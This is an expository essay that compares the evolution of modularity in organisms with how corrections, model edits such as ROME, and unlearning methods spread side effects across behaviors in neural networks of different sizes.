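In 1959 Friedberg tried to evolve computer programs by changing their code at random and keeping the versions that worked best. The attempt failed because almost any change disrupted what a program did. In 1992 Koza succeeded on hard tasks such as predicting protein structure. He stored programs as trees and swapped whole branches between them, which usually kept working pieces of code intact.

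Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, drew a lesson for biology from this contrast. Mutation and selection can improve a system only if random changes sometimes make it better. That depends on how changes in genes translate into changes in traits, which biologists call the genotype-phenotype map. Evolvability is the capacity to produce such useful changes. Like the solubility of a dry sugar cube, this capacity can exist without being displayed, so the differences within a population today are only an indirect guide to it.

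Improvements add up only if progress in one part does not undo earlier progress in another. Wagner and Altenberg therefore expected evolvable organisms to have a modular map from genes to traits, in which each gene mainly affects traits that serve the same function. Their main example is the fruit fly gene *eyeless*. When researchers switched it on in a fly's wings, legs and antennae, extra eyes grew there, with corneas, pigment and photoreceptors that responded to light. The gene affects many traits, but nearly all of them belong to the eye. So a modular map can include very pleiotropic genes, which affect many traits, as long as their effects stay within one functional unit.

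The surveys of gene deletions fit this picture, since the links between genes and traits cluster far more than randomly rewired links do. Some of this clustering may appear only because the surveys miss weak effects. Even so, *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* describes recent studies as favoring modular over universal pleiotropy.

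How modular a mutation looks can also depend on the conditions in which biologists test it. Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020), in *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*, studied hundreds of yeast mutants that had adapted to a shortage of glucose. A small number of inferred traits predicted the mutants' fitness in conditions close to those in which they had evolved. In very different conditions, traits that had barely affected fitness before could affect it a lot. A mutation's effects may therefore seem contained only because biologists tested it in conditions similar to those in which it evolved.

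### Ten modules of ten traits

We can estimate how much modules help by using Fisher's formula for the chance that a random mutation is beneficial. In the earlier example, an organism with 100 traits was 100 units from its optimum, and a mutation that moved it 20 units had about a 0.16 chance of improving it. We can compare this with the same organism when its traits are divided into ten modules of ten, and each mutation moves it 20 units within one randomly chosen module. The figures below are calculated from Fisher's and Orr's formulas, not measured.

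Suppose first that the error is spread evenly, so that each module is about 32 units from its own optimum. (The squares of the ten distances add up to the square of 100.) A mutation now has only ten traits to get right, which makes a good direction easier to hit. But 20 units is a large step when the target is 32 units away, so the mutation overshoots more easily. These two effects cancel:

$$P \approx 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{20\sqrt{10}}{2 \times 31.6}\right) = 1 - \Phi(1) \approx 0.16$$

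Suppose instead that nine modules are already perfect and one is 100 units off. For a mutation in that module, the chance of improvement is much better:

$$P \approx 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{20\sqrt{10}}{2 \times 100}\right) = 1 - \Phi(0.32) \approx 0.38$$

However, nine in ten mutations land in a module that is already perfect, where they can only do harm. Only 4 percent of mutations help, compared with 16 percent in the organism without modules. Adaptation is still about four times faster with modules, because a mutation in the right module typically moves the organism about 6 units along the direct line to the optimum, compared with 2 units without modules, and this gain enters Orr's formula twice.

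Orr's formula for the speed of adaptation extends to modules in the same way:

$$-\frac{dz}{dt} \approx \frac{2r^2}{nz}\sum_i z_i^2\, M(x_i), \qquad x_i = \frac{r\sqrt{m}}{2z_i}$$

Here $m$ is the number of traits in each module and $z_i$ is the distance of module $i$ from its own optimum. Since $M$ is never larger than one half, the speed can't exceed $r^2z/n$, however the traits divide into modules. The $n$ stays in the denominator because an organism with more modules has more places where a mutation can land without helping. If one module of fixed size needs to change and mutations are the best size for it, quadrupling the number of traits makes adaptation four times slower, compared with sixteen times slower in Orr's model.

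Welch and Waxman reached a similar conclusion in 2003 when they added modules to Fisher's model. Modularity partly reduced the cost of complexity, but a minimum cost of $1/n$ always remained. They also found that modularity slowed adaptation under some conditions.

### When modules get in the way

The calculations so far keep Orr's assumption that a mutation's total size doesn't depend on how many traits it affects, which the measurements from yeast and other organisms don't support. Suppose instead that every mutation shifts each trait it touches by about 2 units. A mutation that affects all 100 traits still moves the organism 20 units, but one that affects a single module of ten moves it only about 6. Orr's formula then gives these approximate speeds for the modular organism, relative to one without modules:

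| Distance from the optimum | Error spread evenly | Error in one module |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 50 units | 3 | 6 |

At 100 units, modules slow adaptation even when only one of them needs to change. Each trait receives a tenth as many mutations as it would without modules, and this loss outweighs the benefit of fewer side effects. At 50 units, adaptation is much faster with modules, because a broad mutation's side effects are large compared with the remaining possible gain.

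In 2003, the biologist Thomas Hansen asked whether modularity is necessary for evolvability. Pleiotropy makes the adaptation of one trait interfere with that of another, but it also gives each trait more variation to draw on. Hansen concluded that the most evolvable organisms may often have an intermediate level of integration, especially if the side effects of different genes vary enough to compensate for each other. Welch and Waxman mention that having more traits might also help a population that is stuck because every available change makes it worse, by giving it another dimension along which to improve.

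In a later essay, Altenberg revised part of the original argument, proposing that the advantages credited to modularity really come from an alignment between the changes an organism can produce and the changes that selection favors. Modules can make this alignment easier to reach, but they don't guarantee it. In the calculation with ten modules, the modular organism does well when the whole error sits inside one module, but it would lose most of that advantage if the error consisted of one bad trait in each module.

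### How can modules arise?

Plant breeders have made a mutation less pleiotropic on purpose. Pavličev and Cheverud (2015), in *Constraints Evolve*, describe *opaque-2*, a mutation that doubles the amount of the amino acid lysine in the starchy part of a corn kernel. The mutation also made the kernels soft, bitter and vulnerable to insects. Breeders then found variants of other genes that suppressed these side effects and combined them with *opaque-2* to produce hard kernels that were still rich in lysine. Pavličev and Cheverud use this and similar cases to argue that a mutation's side effects can evolve.

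The origin of modules is a puzzle because modularity helps future adaptation, while selection acts on present fitness. Wagner and Altenberg suggested that selection might suppress side effects between two groups of traits when one group is under pressure to change and the other to stay the same. In a simulation of this idea with 100 genes and 200 individuals, the genes' effects shifted in the expected direction, but slowly. The shift continued for about 4,000 generations, during which the trait under pressure to change moved by about 14 standard deviations.

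Kashtan and Alon proposed a stronger force in 2005. They evolved simulated networks under goals that kept changing but always combined the same subgoals. One task used an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. A network had to recognize certain patterns on each side, and the goal alternated between reporting whether both sides contained one and whether either side did, so only the last step changed. These networks evolved separate modules and adapted quickly when the goal switched, while networks evolved under a constant goal were non-modular and adapted more slowly. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations.

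It is unclear whether natural environments change in this way often or fast enough. The result also depends on how mutations work. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that modular goals led to modular structures when a mutation multiplied the strength of a connection by a random factor, but not when it added a random amount. This is plausible, since multiplication leaves a connection of zero strength at zero, while addition keeps bringing unwanted connections back. Gradient descent also changes weights by addition, though not at random.

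### Modules from costly connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, produced modular networks without changing the goal. Their idea was that connections such as nerve fibers take material to build and energy to run, and that a network may become modular as a by-product of limiting them.

They used the retina task, with the fixed goal of reporting whether there was a pattern on both sides. Populations of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations, and they repeated each experiment 50 times. Selection favored only correct answers in one version, while in the other it also favored short connections, but only a quarter of the time.

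Clune and colleagues measured modularity with a standard score called $Q$. They divided each network into the most distinct groups possible, then took the share of connections that fell inside the groups and subtracted the share expected by chance. If a network splits into two equal halves, about 50 percent of its connections would fall inside the halves by chance. A $Q$ of 0.42 would then mean that about 92 percent are inside, and a $Q$ of 0.18 would mean that about 68 percent are.

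| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and short connections |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity ($Q$) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The last two rows are the most direct evidence that modular networks are easier to change. Clune and colleagues took 50 networks that had evolved with a penalty on connections and 50 that had evolved without one, all of which already performed perfectly. They then switched the goal and counted the generations until performance was perfect again. The networks that had evolved with the penalty took about a twentieth as many generations.

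Modularity may not explain all of this, for two reasons. First, the more modular networks also had fewer nodes and connections, so evolution had fewer settings to adjust. Clune and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the better performance. Second, the new goal was close to ideal for a modular network, because the parts that recognized patterns could stay unchanged. It corresponds to the case in Fisher's model where a single module is off its optimum, so we can infer little from it about a new task that requires changes everywhere.

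### Narrower effects without a designed task

The retina task has a left half and a right half, so a good solution can be divided the same way. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* (Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon, 2011) used a task with no such obvious division. Each network received one number and had to produce another, and the correct answers followed a curve. Seven curves, from simple to very wavy, served as easier and harder environments. The networks had between 4 and 19 nodes and evolved in populations of 500 for up to 10 million generations.

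Le Nagard and colleagues treated the outputs at 100 points along the curve as 100 traits, and measured how evenly a mutation's effects spread over them. In the simplest networks, a typical mutation shifted most of the curve. As networks adapted to the more demanding curves, the effects of mutations became narrower, so selection could adjust one stretch of the curve without disrupting the rest. In one set of 19-node networks, none got past 40 percent of the maximum fitness until the average mutation affected the equivalent of fewer than 45 traits. Of 1,368 evolved networks, 1,296 were significantly more modular than expected by chance, though modularity was only moderately correlated with how narrow the effects were.

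The networks with narrower effects reached a better final fit, but Le Nagard and colleagues did not test whether they also adapted faster, so this experiment supports a weaker claim than the one by Clune and colleagues. The experiment also showed that a larger network is not necessarily more complex. Going from 4 to 19 nodes multiplied the number of adjustable weights by 15, but on the simplest curve it did not change the number of independent ways in which mutations could alter a network's output. The difficulty of the task affected complexity more than network size did. When networks that had adapted to a very wavy curve were moved to a simpler one, they gradually lost the extra complexity, which suggests that keeping many traits independent has a disadvantage.

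A system can also stay adaptable without becoming more modular. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks in an arms race between hosts and parasites. New responses kept arising because the networks had become very sensitive to mutations, and modularity did not increase under any combination of settings.

### Do results from tiny networks hold for larger ones?

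The networks in the retina experiment had at most 23 nodes, counting inputs and outputs. Tosh writes in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* that most work on the evolution of modularity has used 50 nodes or fewer, while even modest biological networks can have thousands or millions. The value of modules may change with size. In an earlier study, Tosh and McNally fixed the wiring of modular and non-modular networks in advance and compared how well they told one set of inputs from another. The modular network did worse than one of the two non-modular networks when each had 25 nodes, but better than both when each had 145. A plausible reason is that each part of a large, densely connected network receives a lot of input irrelevant to its job.

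Tosh then let the wiring of the 145-node networks evolve, with connections switching on and off at random, to test whether the better, modular design would emerge. Tosh varied the mutation rates, the starting wiring, the task and the network size, but in every run with gradual changes the network settled into a non-modular arrangement that no small change could improve. Modular networks did emerge when Tosh allowed evolution to copy a whole working subnetwork at once. So a process that improves a large network in small steps can fail to produce a modular design even when that design is better.

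## Does the biological argument carry over to trained networks?

The argument carries over only in part. As in Fisher's model, a change that improves one thing in a network tends to affect others. But Fisher and Orr assumed that changes are random, while developers choose theirs. In their theory, improvement gets harder as the number of traits grows, whereas a network's scale is its number of parameters, which are more like genes. A larger network may offer more ways to change one behavior without affecting others, but it also has more behaviors to disturb, so the theory doesn't settle whether it is harder to correct.

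### Parameters are closer to genes than to traits

If a network is like an organism, its weights correspond to genes, its behaviors to traits, and a low loss to high fitness. A weight that affects several behaviors is then pleiotropic. The analogy is harder to apply to network size. Doubling a network's width roughly quadruples the number of weights. If the larger network learns to do exactly what the smaller one did, its biological equivalent is an organism with about four times as many genes and the same traits. Fisher's formula contains the number of traits but not the number of genes, so it predicts no difference between the two networks.

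The cost of complexity would therefore apply to larger models only if they also had more behaviors to keep correct. They probably do, but the simulations by Le Nagard and colleagues showed that parameter count is a poor predictor of the number of such behaviors.

Natural selection also has an advantage over developers, who can choose the direction of a change but can miss a harmful side effect they didn't test for. Mutations are random, but an animal whose mutation has a harmful side effect tends to leave fewer offspring, whether or not anyone measures that effect.

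### Random steps and chosen ones

Choosing the direction of a change removes the disadvantage of complexity for everything the developer measures. In the earlier example, a random mutation of 20 units helped an organism with 100 traits about 16 percent of the time. A mutation of the same size aimed straight at the optimum would always move the organism 20 units closer, whether it had 100 traits or 100,000. Gradient descent comes close to this for the loss it minimizes, but it doesn't aim its steps at improving behaviors that the loss doesn't cover.

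If larger models were like Fisher's more complex organisms, a random change should be less likely to improve them. Gan and Isola (2026) tested this directly in *Neural Thickets* and found the opposite. They added random noise to every weight of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often the model got better at a task, such as solving math problems. The share of helpful changes rose steadily with model size. The result is more surprising because the noise per weight was the same in every model, so the total change was about eight times larger in the largest model than in the smallest.

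Gan and Isola also ranked 500 random changes by their effect on each of seven tasks in math, programming, story writing and chemistry. The rankings for different tasks agreed less in larger models. They describe the changes as specialists that help with some tasks and hurt others, but a lower correlation between effects does not necessarily mean that the tasks conflict.

Some of the improvement was superficial. When Gan and Isola combined the 50 best changes to a 3-billion-parameter model by majority vote, 19 percentage points of its accuracy on grade-school math problems came from fixing the format of answers and 12 from correcting wrong answers. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing the weights. They added fixed random amounts to a model's scores for each possible next token, kept the versions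 that did best on a small test, and combined their answers by vote. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of harder math problems from 63 to 81 percent, compared with 75 percent for random weight changes. Their results explain the gains from selection and voting better than they explain why helpful changes become more common with size, and their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters.

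A third group tried 300 random changes at several noise levels in each of 18 models and kept the best 20 (*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, 2026). On average, only a fifth of those 20 still helped on new math problems, and in six models none did. So there is modest evidence that random changes help large models more often. The effect may partly reflect a few recurring faults, such as poor formatting, that many different changes can fix. This would fit Fisher's model, in which random changes are most likely to help when there is a lot left to improve.

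### How a change reaches a behavior it wasn't aimed at

Let $L_j$ be the loss on behavior $j$, such as answering questions about chemistry. If a correction changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, calculus gives the approximate effect on that loss:

$$L_j(\theta + \Delta\theta) - L_j(\theta) \;\approx\; \nabla L_j \cdot \Delta\theta$$

The right-hand side is an inner product. For each weight, we multiply the change in the weight by the slope of $L_j$ with respect to it, and then add up the results. If the correction is a gradient step on another behavior $i$, then $\Delta\theta = -\eta \nabla L_i$, and the side effect is

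$$-\eta\, \nabla L_i \cdot \nabla L_j = -\eta\, \|\nabla L_i\|\, \|\nabla L_j\| \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is positive, the correction improves behavior $j$ as well. If it is negative, behavior $j$ gets worse, and if it is zero, nothing happens to $j$ at this level of approximation.

A change to the weights can therefore correct one behavior without affecting another, even if every weight is pleiotropic. Suppose a network has two weights, and raising either by one unit raises the loss on behavior A by one unit. For behavior B, the slopes are $+1$ for the first weight and $-1$ for the second. Lowering both weights by 0.1 reduces the loss on A by 0.2 and doesn't change the loss on B, because the two effects on B cancel. A mutation in a single gene can't do this, so evolution needs further mutations to compensate for the side effects,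 as in high-lysine corn.

Developers can produce such cancellations deliberately by subtracting from a step the part that would affect a protected behavior. This reduces progress on the target. If the cosine between the two gradients is 0.5, the remaining step makes 75 percent of the original progress, and if the cosine is 0.9, only 19 percent. With many protected behaviors, a step that avoids affecting any of them exists as long as the target's gradient isn't a combination of theirs, and a model with billions of weights has many possible directions for such a step. Some editing methods apply this idea by confining changes to directions that hardly affect stored facts. But the subtraction works only for behaviors whose gradients somebody has computed.

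The first-order approximation also works only for small changes. Dufour and colleagues compared it with the actual effect of random weight changes on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. With a typical change of 0.001 per weight, the approximation reproduced 90 percent of the cases in which the model's preferred next token changed. At 0.004 per weight it reproduced 47 percent, and at 0.006 only 25 percent. A large correction can thus have side effects even if the inner product is zero.

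A step chosen by gradient descent may also make the next one harder. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a network by gradient descent on a changing objective and compared it with a network that took random steps of the same length. They measured interference using the cosines between gradients for different inputs, and found more of it after gradient descent. The loss also curved more sharply, and they consider this sharper curvature an important reason why networks lose the ability to learn new things.

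### Editing one fact in one layer

Model editing allows a more exact calculation, because methods such as ROME change a single matrix. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats part of a middle layer as a memory. It multiplies a vector $k$, the key, which represents a subject such as the Space Needle, by a matrix $W$. The result is the value, a vector that carries what the model recalls about the subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME replaces $W$ with a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that turns the Space Needle's key $k_*$ into a new value $v_*$.

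The simplest such matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^T}{k_*^T k_*}$$

This is a rank-one update, meaning that every column of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector, here the desired change in the value, $v_* - Wk_*$. When another key $k_j$ goes through the new matrix, its value shifts by the same vector, multiplied by

$$\frac{k_*^T k_j}{k_*^T k_*}$$

For keys of equal length, this is the cosine of the angle between them. The edit has no effect on a key at right angles to $k_*$, while a key with a cosine of 0.6 gets 60 percent of the change.

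Many keys have a lot in common, however, so this simple update would spread widely. ROME reduces the problem by taking account of which directions are common. The actual update is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where $C$ is the (uncentered) covariance of the keys, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, work out what this does to another key. Its value shifts by the desired change multiplied by

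$$\rho_j = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k_j}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The factor $C^{-1}$ gives little weight to directions that many keys share. The keys $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(3, 0, 1)$, for example, have a cosine of 0.9, almost entirely because of the first direction. If the variance across all keys is 100 times as large in that direction as in each of the other two, $\rho_j$ is about 0.08. The edit then relies mostly on what distinguishes the two subjects, and the side effect falls from 90 percent of the intended change to about 8 percent.

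### More room, and more to disturb

If these overlaps were purely accidental, they would resemble those between random directions, whose cosine in a space with $d$ dimensions averages zero and typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. That magnitude is 0.031 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.008 for 16,384. An edit would then shift the value for an unrelated key by about 3 percent of the intended change in the narrower layer and by less than 1 percent in the wider one.

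The total disturbance also depends on how many behaviors there are. If there are $M$ of them (no relation to Orr's function $M(x)$), each squared overlap averages $1/d$, so they add up to about $M/d$:

| Dimensions | Typical overlap | Behaviors | Summed squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 100,000 | 98 |
| 16,384 | 0.008 | 100,000 | 6 |
| 16,384 | 0.008 | 1.6 million | 98 |
| 16,384 | 0.008 | 25.6 million | 1,563 |

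As the number of dimensions grows, the sum falls if the number of behaviors stays the same, holds steady if that number grows in proportion to the dimensions, and rises if it grows faster.

But a tiny shift may not change an answer. Suppose an answer changes only if its value shifts by at least 10 percent of the edit. With random directions and 1,024 dimensions, about 140 of 100,000 behaviors would pass that threshold. With 16,384 dimensions, 10 percent is almost 13 times the typical overlap, and none of even 25.6 million behaviors would pass. So if overlaps are accidental and answers have some margin for error, width protects a model very well from the side effects of a single edit. The sum matters more when small shifts accumulate, for example over many edits.

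### Superposition in real models

A trained network has more features (properties of its input, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog") than dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap, even though they aren't random. This is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, a common type of unit, sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. But if all three features are equally active, they cancel out, and the network can't distinguish this from none being active.

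Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. The ReLU hides the interference between them in normal use, but it does not protect against interference from a later edit. If these three directions were the keys of a linear layer, the simple update for one would shift the values of the other two by half the intended change, in the opposite direction.

Rearranging the directions can't reduce their total squared overlap by much. For $M$ directions in $d$ dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the sum of squared overlaps over all pairs, which works out to $M/d - 1$ per direction. Random directions average almost exactly $M/d$. With 100,000 directions in 1,024 dimensions, the best possible arrangement would reduce the average sum per direction from about 98 to 97.

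Overlap falls with width in at least one part of real language models, the final matrix, which produces the score for each possible next token. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. Each token has its own direction in this matrix, and the mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/d$, as it would for random ones. However, a vocabulary hardly grows as a model gets wider, so this result corresponds to the first two rows of the table, in which the number of behaviors stays fixed. It is less informative about facts and skills, which larger models presumably have more of.

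Width also grows more slowly than parameter count. Liu and colleagues estimate that in the Chinchilla models, a family built to study scaling, parameter count rose with about the 2.5th power of width. Ten times as many parameters would then make a model about 2.5 times as wide and reduce the typical overlap by 37 percent. If the number of stored facts grew in proportion to parameters and the facts were divided evenly among the layers, the summed squared overlap in each layer would rise about 2.5-fold. Liu and colleagues add that beyond 70 billion parameters, developers seem to have mainly made models deeper, which doesn't give the features in any one layer more dimensions.

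Hu and colleagues measured $\rho_j$, the overlap that matters for editing, between 128 facts in models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large. Within each family, the distribution tended to become more sharply peaked as models grew, which they interpret as weaker superposition. They measured this with kurtosis, which describes the shape of a distribution, not the typical size of an overlap. Kurtosis would also rise if most overlaps shrank while a few stayed large. The Llama 2 models had lower kurtosis than some much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, so architecture or training data seems to matter as well as size.

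### Overlap that serves a purpose

Some large overlaps persisted in larger models. In the first layer of three GPT-2 models and the larger GPT-J, Hu and colleagues found an overlap above 0.95 between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. An edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would do the same for Bukovsky. The researchers suggest that such pairs are closely related facts. But the overlap may instead come from the names' spelling, since both end in "ovsky" and methods like ROME take the key from the last token of the name. Another of their pairs, Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, also has matching endings. If spelling is the reason, the overlap should be weaker in the middle layers, where the network has combined the name's parts and where ROME makes its edits.

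In either case, the network treats two inputs alike because the same operation is useful for both, not because it lacks the dimensions to represent them separately. Adding dimensions should reduce accidental overlap, but that gives no reason to expect less shared computation. Shared computation could even grow if larger models are better at finding what different tasks have in common.

Languages provide a good test. Researchers at Anthropic asked their model Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found that the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness activated each time. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) reports that the share of neurons serving several languages also rises from one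 generation of a model family to the next, though newer generations differ in more than size. However, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) reports no steady relationship between parameter count and how similarly models handle subject-verb agreement in 16 languages.

The amount of sharing researchers find also depends on whether they look at whole components or individual neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identifies 17 components in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that matter for all six tasks in the study. Fourteen are MLP blocks, the kind of component that ROME edits. But the individual neurons involved were much more specific to each task, so two behaviors can rely on the same block without relying on the same weights to the same degree.

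Shared computation can help a correction. If a model has one representation of a dangerous request for all languages, teaching it to refuse in English may make it refuse in Chinese too. But if the developer wants to change only the English behavior, the change in Chinese is a side effect. The cosine between the two gradients in the earlier formula is close to 1, so removing the side effect would also remove most of the progress on the target. Extra parameters help with this only if the larger network learns to control refusal separately in the two languages.

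### Frank's case for large parameter spaces

In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2026) argues from machine learning to biology and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Orr's. He treats natural selection as a learning algorithm, with the connections in an organism's gene regulation as the parameters, past environments as the training data, and new environments as the test data. Very large networks often do better on new data than smaller ones, so Frank expects organisms with more complex regulation to find more general solutions.

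The argument depends on a pattern called double descent. As a network gets more parameters, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak when the network has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, because it must use all of them to reproduce the noise in the data. With still more parameters, the error falls again. Many different parameter settings now fit the data equally well, and training tends to find simple, smooth solutions because they occupy more of the parameter space. The extra dimensions also help separate real patterns from noise and spread the remaining errors thinly.

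Frank predicts that yeast generalize better than bacteria, multicellular organisms better than single-celled ones, and older regulatory circuits better than recent ones. The article offers no new data to support these predictions. The second fall in error also requires gene networks to have more adjustable connections than their evolutionary past has constrained, and it is unclear whether they do.

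Orr and Frank could both be right, since they count different things and ask different questions. Orr counts the traits that must be kept right, and calculates how much having more of them slows a population's improvement through random changes. Frank counts parameters, and asks whether having more of them helps what a system has already learned work in a new situation. A general solution needs fewer corrections, and a correction that fits it should spread easily to similar cases. But a narrow exception, such as a single false fact or a refusal in only one context, may be harder to make without side effects, because a general solution shares computation across cases.

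### What each account predicts

These arguments lead to different predictions about what happens when developers make equally successful corrections to a small and a large model:

| What matters most | Effect of size on unrelated behaviors | Effect of size on related behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental overlap, with behaviors growing no faster than width | Less damage | Less damage |
| Accidental overlap, with behaviors growing faster than width | Smaller shifts in each, but more in total | The same |
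| Shared computation | Little change | As much damage or more |

If the ability to choose a clean direction matters most, larger models should benefit more when developers protect a list of behaviors, but corrections may still damage behaviors that aren't on the list. An average over all side effects could hide these differences, since less damage to unrelated behaviors might offset more damage to related ones.

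Side effects also grow with the number of corrections. Accidental shifts point in random directions and partly cancel, so after 1,000 edits of similar size the typical shift would be about 32 times as large as after one. In a layer with 16,384 dimensions, it would grow from under 1 percent of the size of an edit to about 25 percent. Shifts from shared computation can add up much faster when the edits push in the same direction. A large model might therefore show hardly any damage after one edit but still break down after thousands.

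## Does unlearning cost larger models more?

The few available comparisons, all of models with at most 13 billion parameters, don't show that unlearning harms larger models more. After the same unlearning treatment, larger models tend to keep more of what developers wanted to remove, but also more of everything else. This would be expected if the treatment affects them less. Larger models also tend to know the material better beforehand, which makes most of the results hard to interpret. The clearest sign that side effects shrink with size comes from a method that suppresses knowledge during a model's original training. A standard method applied after training showed no such trend at the same sizes.

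### How developers make a model forget

Gradient ascent is gradient descent on the forget-set loss, $L_F$, with the sign reversed:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla L_F(\theta)$$

With no limit on that loss, the method can destroy a model's other abilities. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) used it to remove a set of news articles from a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's score on questions about the articles it should have kept fell from 55 out of 100 to 0.

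Most methods therefore add a term that protects the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the push against the forget set fade as it succeeds. It multiplies each gradient-ascent step by

$$\frac{2}{1 + (p_0/p)^{\beta}}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability that the original model gave to a forget-set text, $p$ is its current probability, and $\beta$ is a setting. At the start the two probabilities are equal and the factor is 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a text of 100 tokens, the factor is down to about 1 percent by the time each token has lost about 40 percent of its probability.

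Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its output. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activity of a middle layer when the model reads text $x$. RMU minimizes

$$\|h_\theta(x_F) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h_\theta(x_R) - h_{\theta_0}(x_R)\|^2$$

where $x_F$ is forget-set text, $x_R$ is retain-set text, $\theta_0$ is the original set of weights, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets how far to push. The first term replaces the layer's activity on forget-set text with something the later layers can't use. The second keeps its activity on retain-set text as it was, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

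In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) intervened earlier, while training their models from scratch. They filtered medical documents out of the training text and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one gradient-ascent step on the most clearly medical of the removed documents. The ordinary steps repair much of the damage to other abilities, so the method doesn't need a retain term. It isn't strictly a targeted correction, because it doesn't start from a trained model, but it does test whether a larger network can lack knowledge of one subject while keeping knowledge of a neighboring one.

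The tradeoff between forgetting and general damage changes as a treatment gets stronger. When Glarou and Jaggi increased the strength of suppression, the medical knowledge at first became much harder to restore, with little loss of general ability. Beyond some point, further increases greatly damaged general ability and made the knowledge hardly any harder to restore.

### Related knowledge suffers most

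The amount of damage researchers find also depends on which passages they test. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten topics, and ran a separate unlearning for each set. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on passages about other topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points, respectively.

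The order was the same for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and for two other methods, one of them NPO. But those two methods had a much smaller effect, raising perplexity on the forget sets by only 5 to 65 percent.

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before unlearning, using only measurements of the texts. The best single predictor was the average distance between the forget set and the test passages in a space where similar texts lie close together. This fits the idea that a correction spreads to behaviors whose gradients point in a similar direction, since similar texts presumably have similar gradients. But similarity doesn't fully explain the damage, because accuracy fell nearly as much on unrelated topics as on other passages about the same topic.

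Both models are about the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether this pattern changes with scale. But the pattern means that the result of comparing small and large models could depend on how close the retained material is to the forget set.

### Are larger models harder to make forget?

Unlearning seems to be harder in larger models in one sense. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained four models with 20 to 210 million parameters on the biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions and answers about half of those people. They then used gradient ascent to remove one kind of fact, such as people's employers, but applied it only to the questions and answers, not to the biographies. The larger models lost more of their ability to answer the questions but kept more of the biographies, and could more often correctly finish a sentence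 about where someone worked when given its start.

All four models completed nearly all the biographies correctly before unlearning, so the larger ones had no obvious advantage at the start. Knowledge may be harder to erase from a larger model, or the change in the larger models may have stayed closer to what the training targeted, which was answering questions. A narrower change would mean a smaller side effect for a developer who wants to change one answer, but it would be a failure for one who wants to remove the underlying knowledge.

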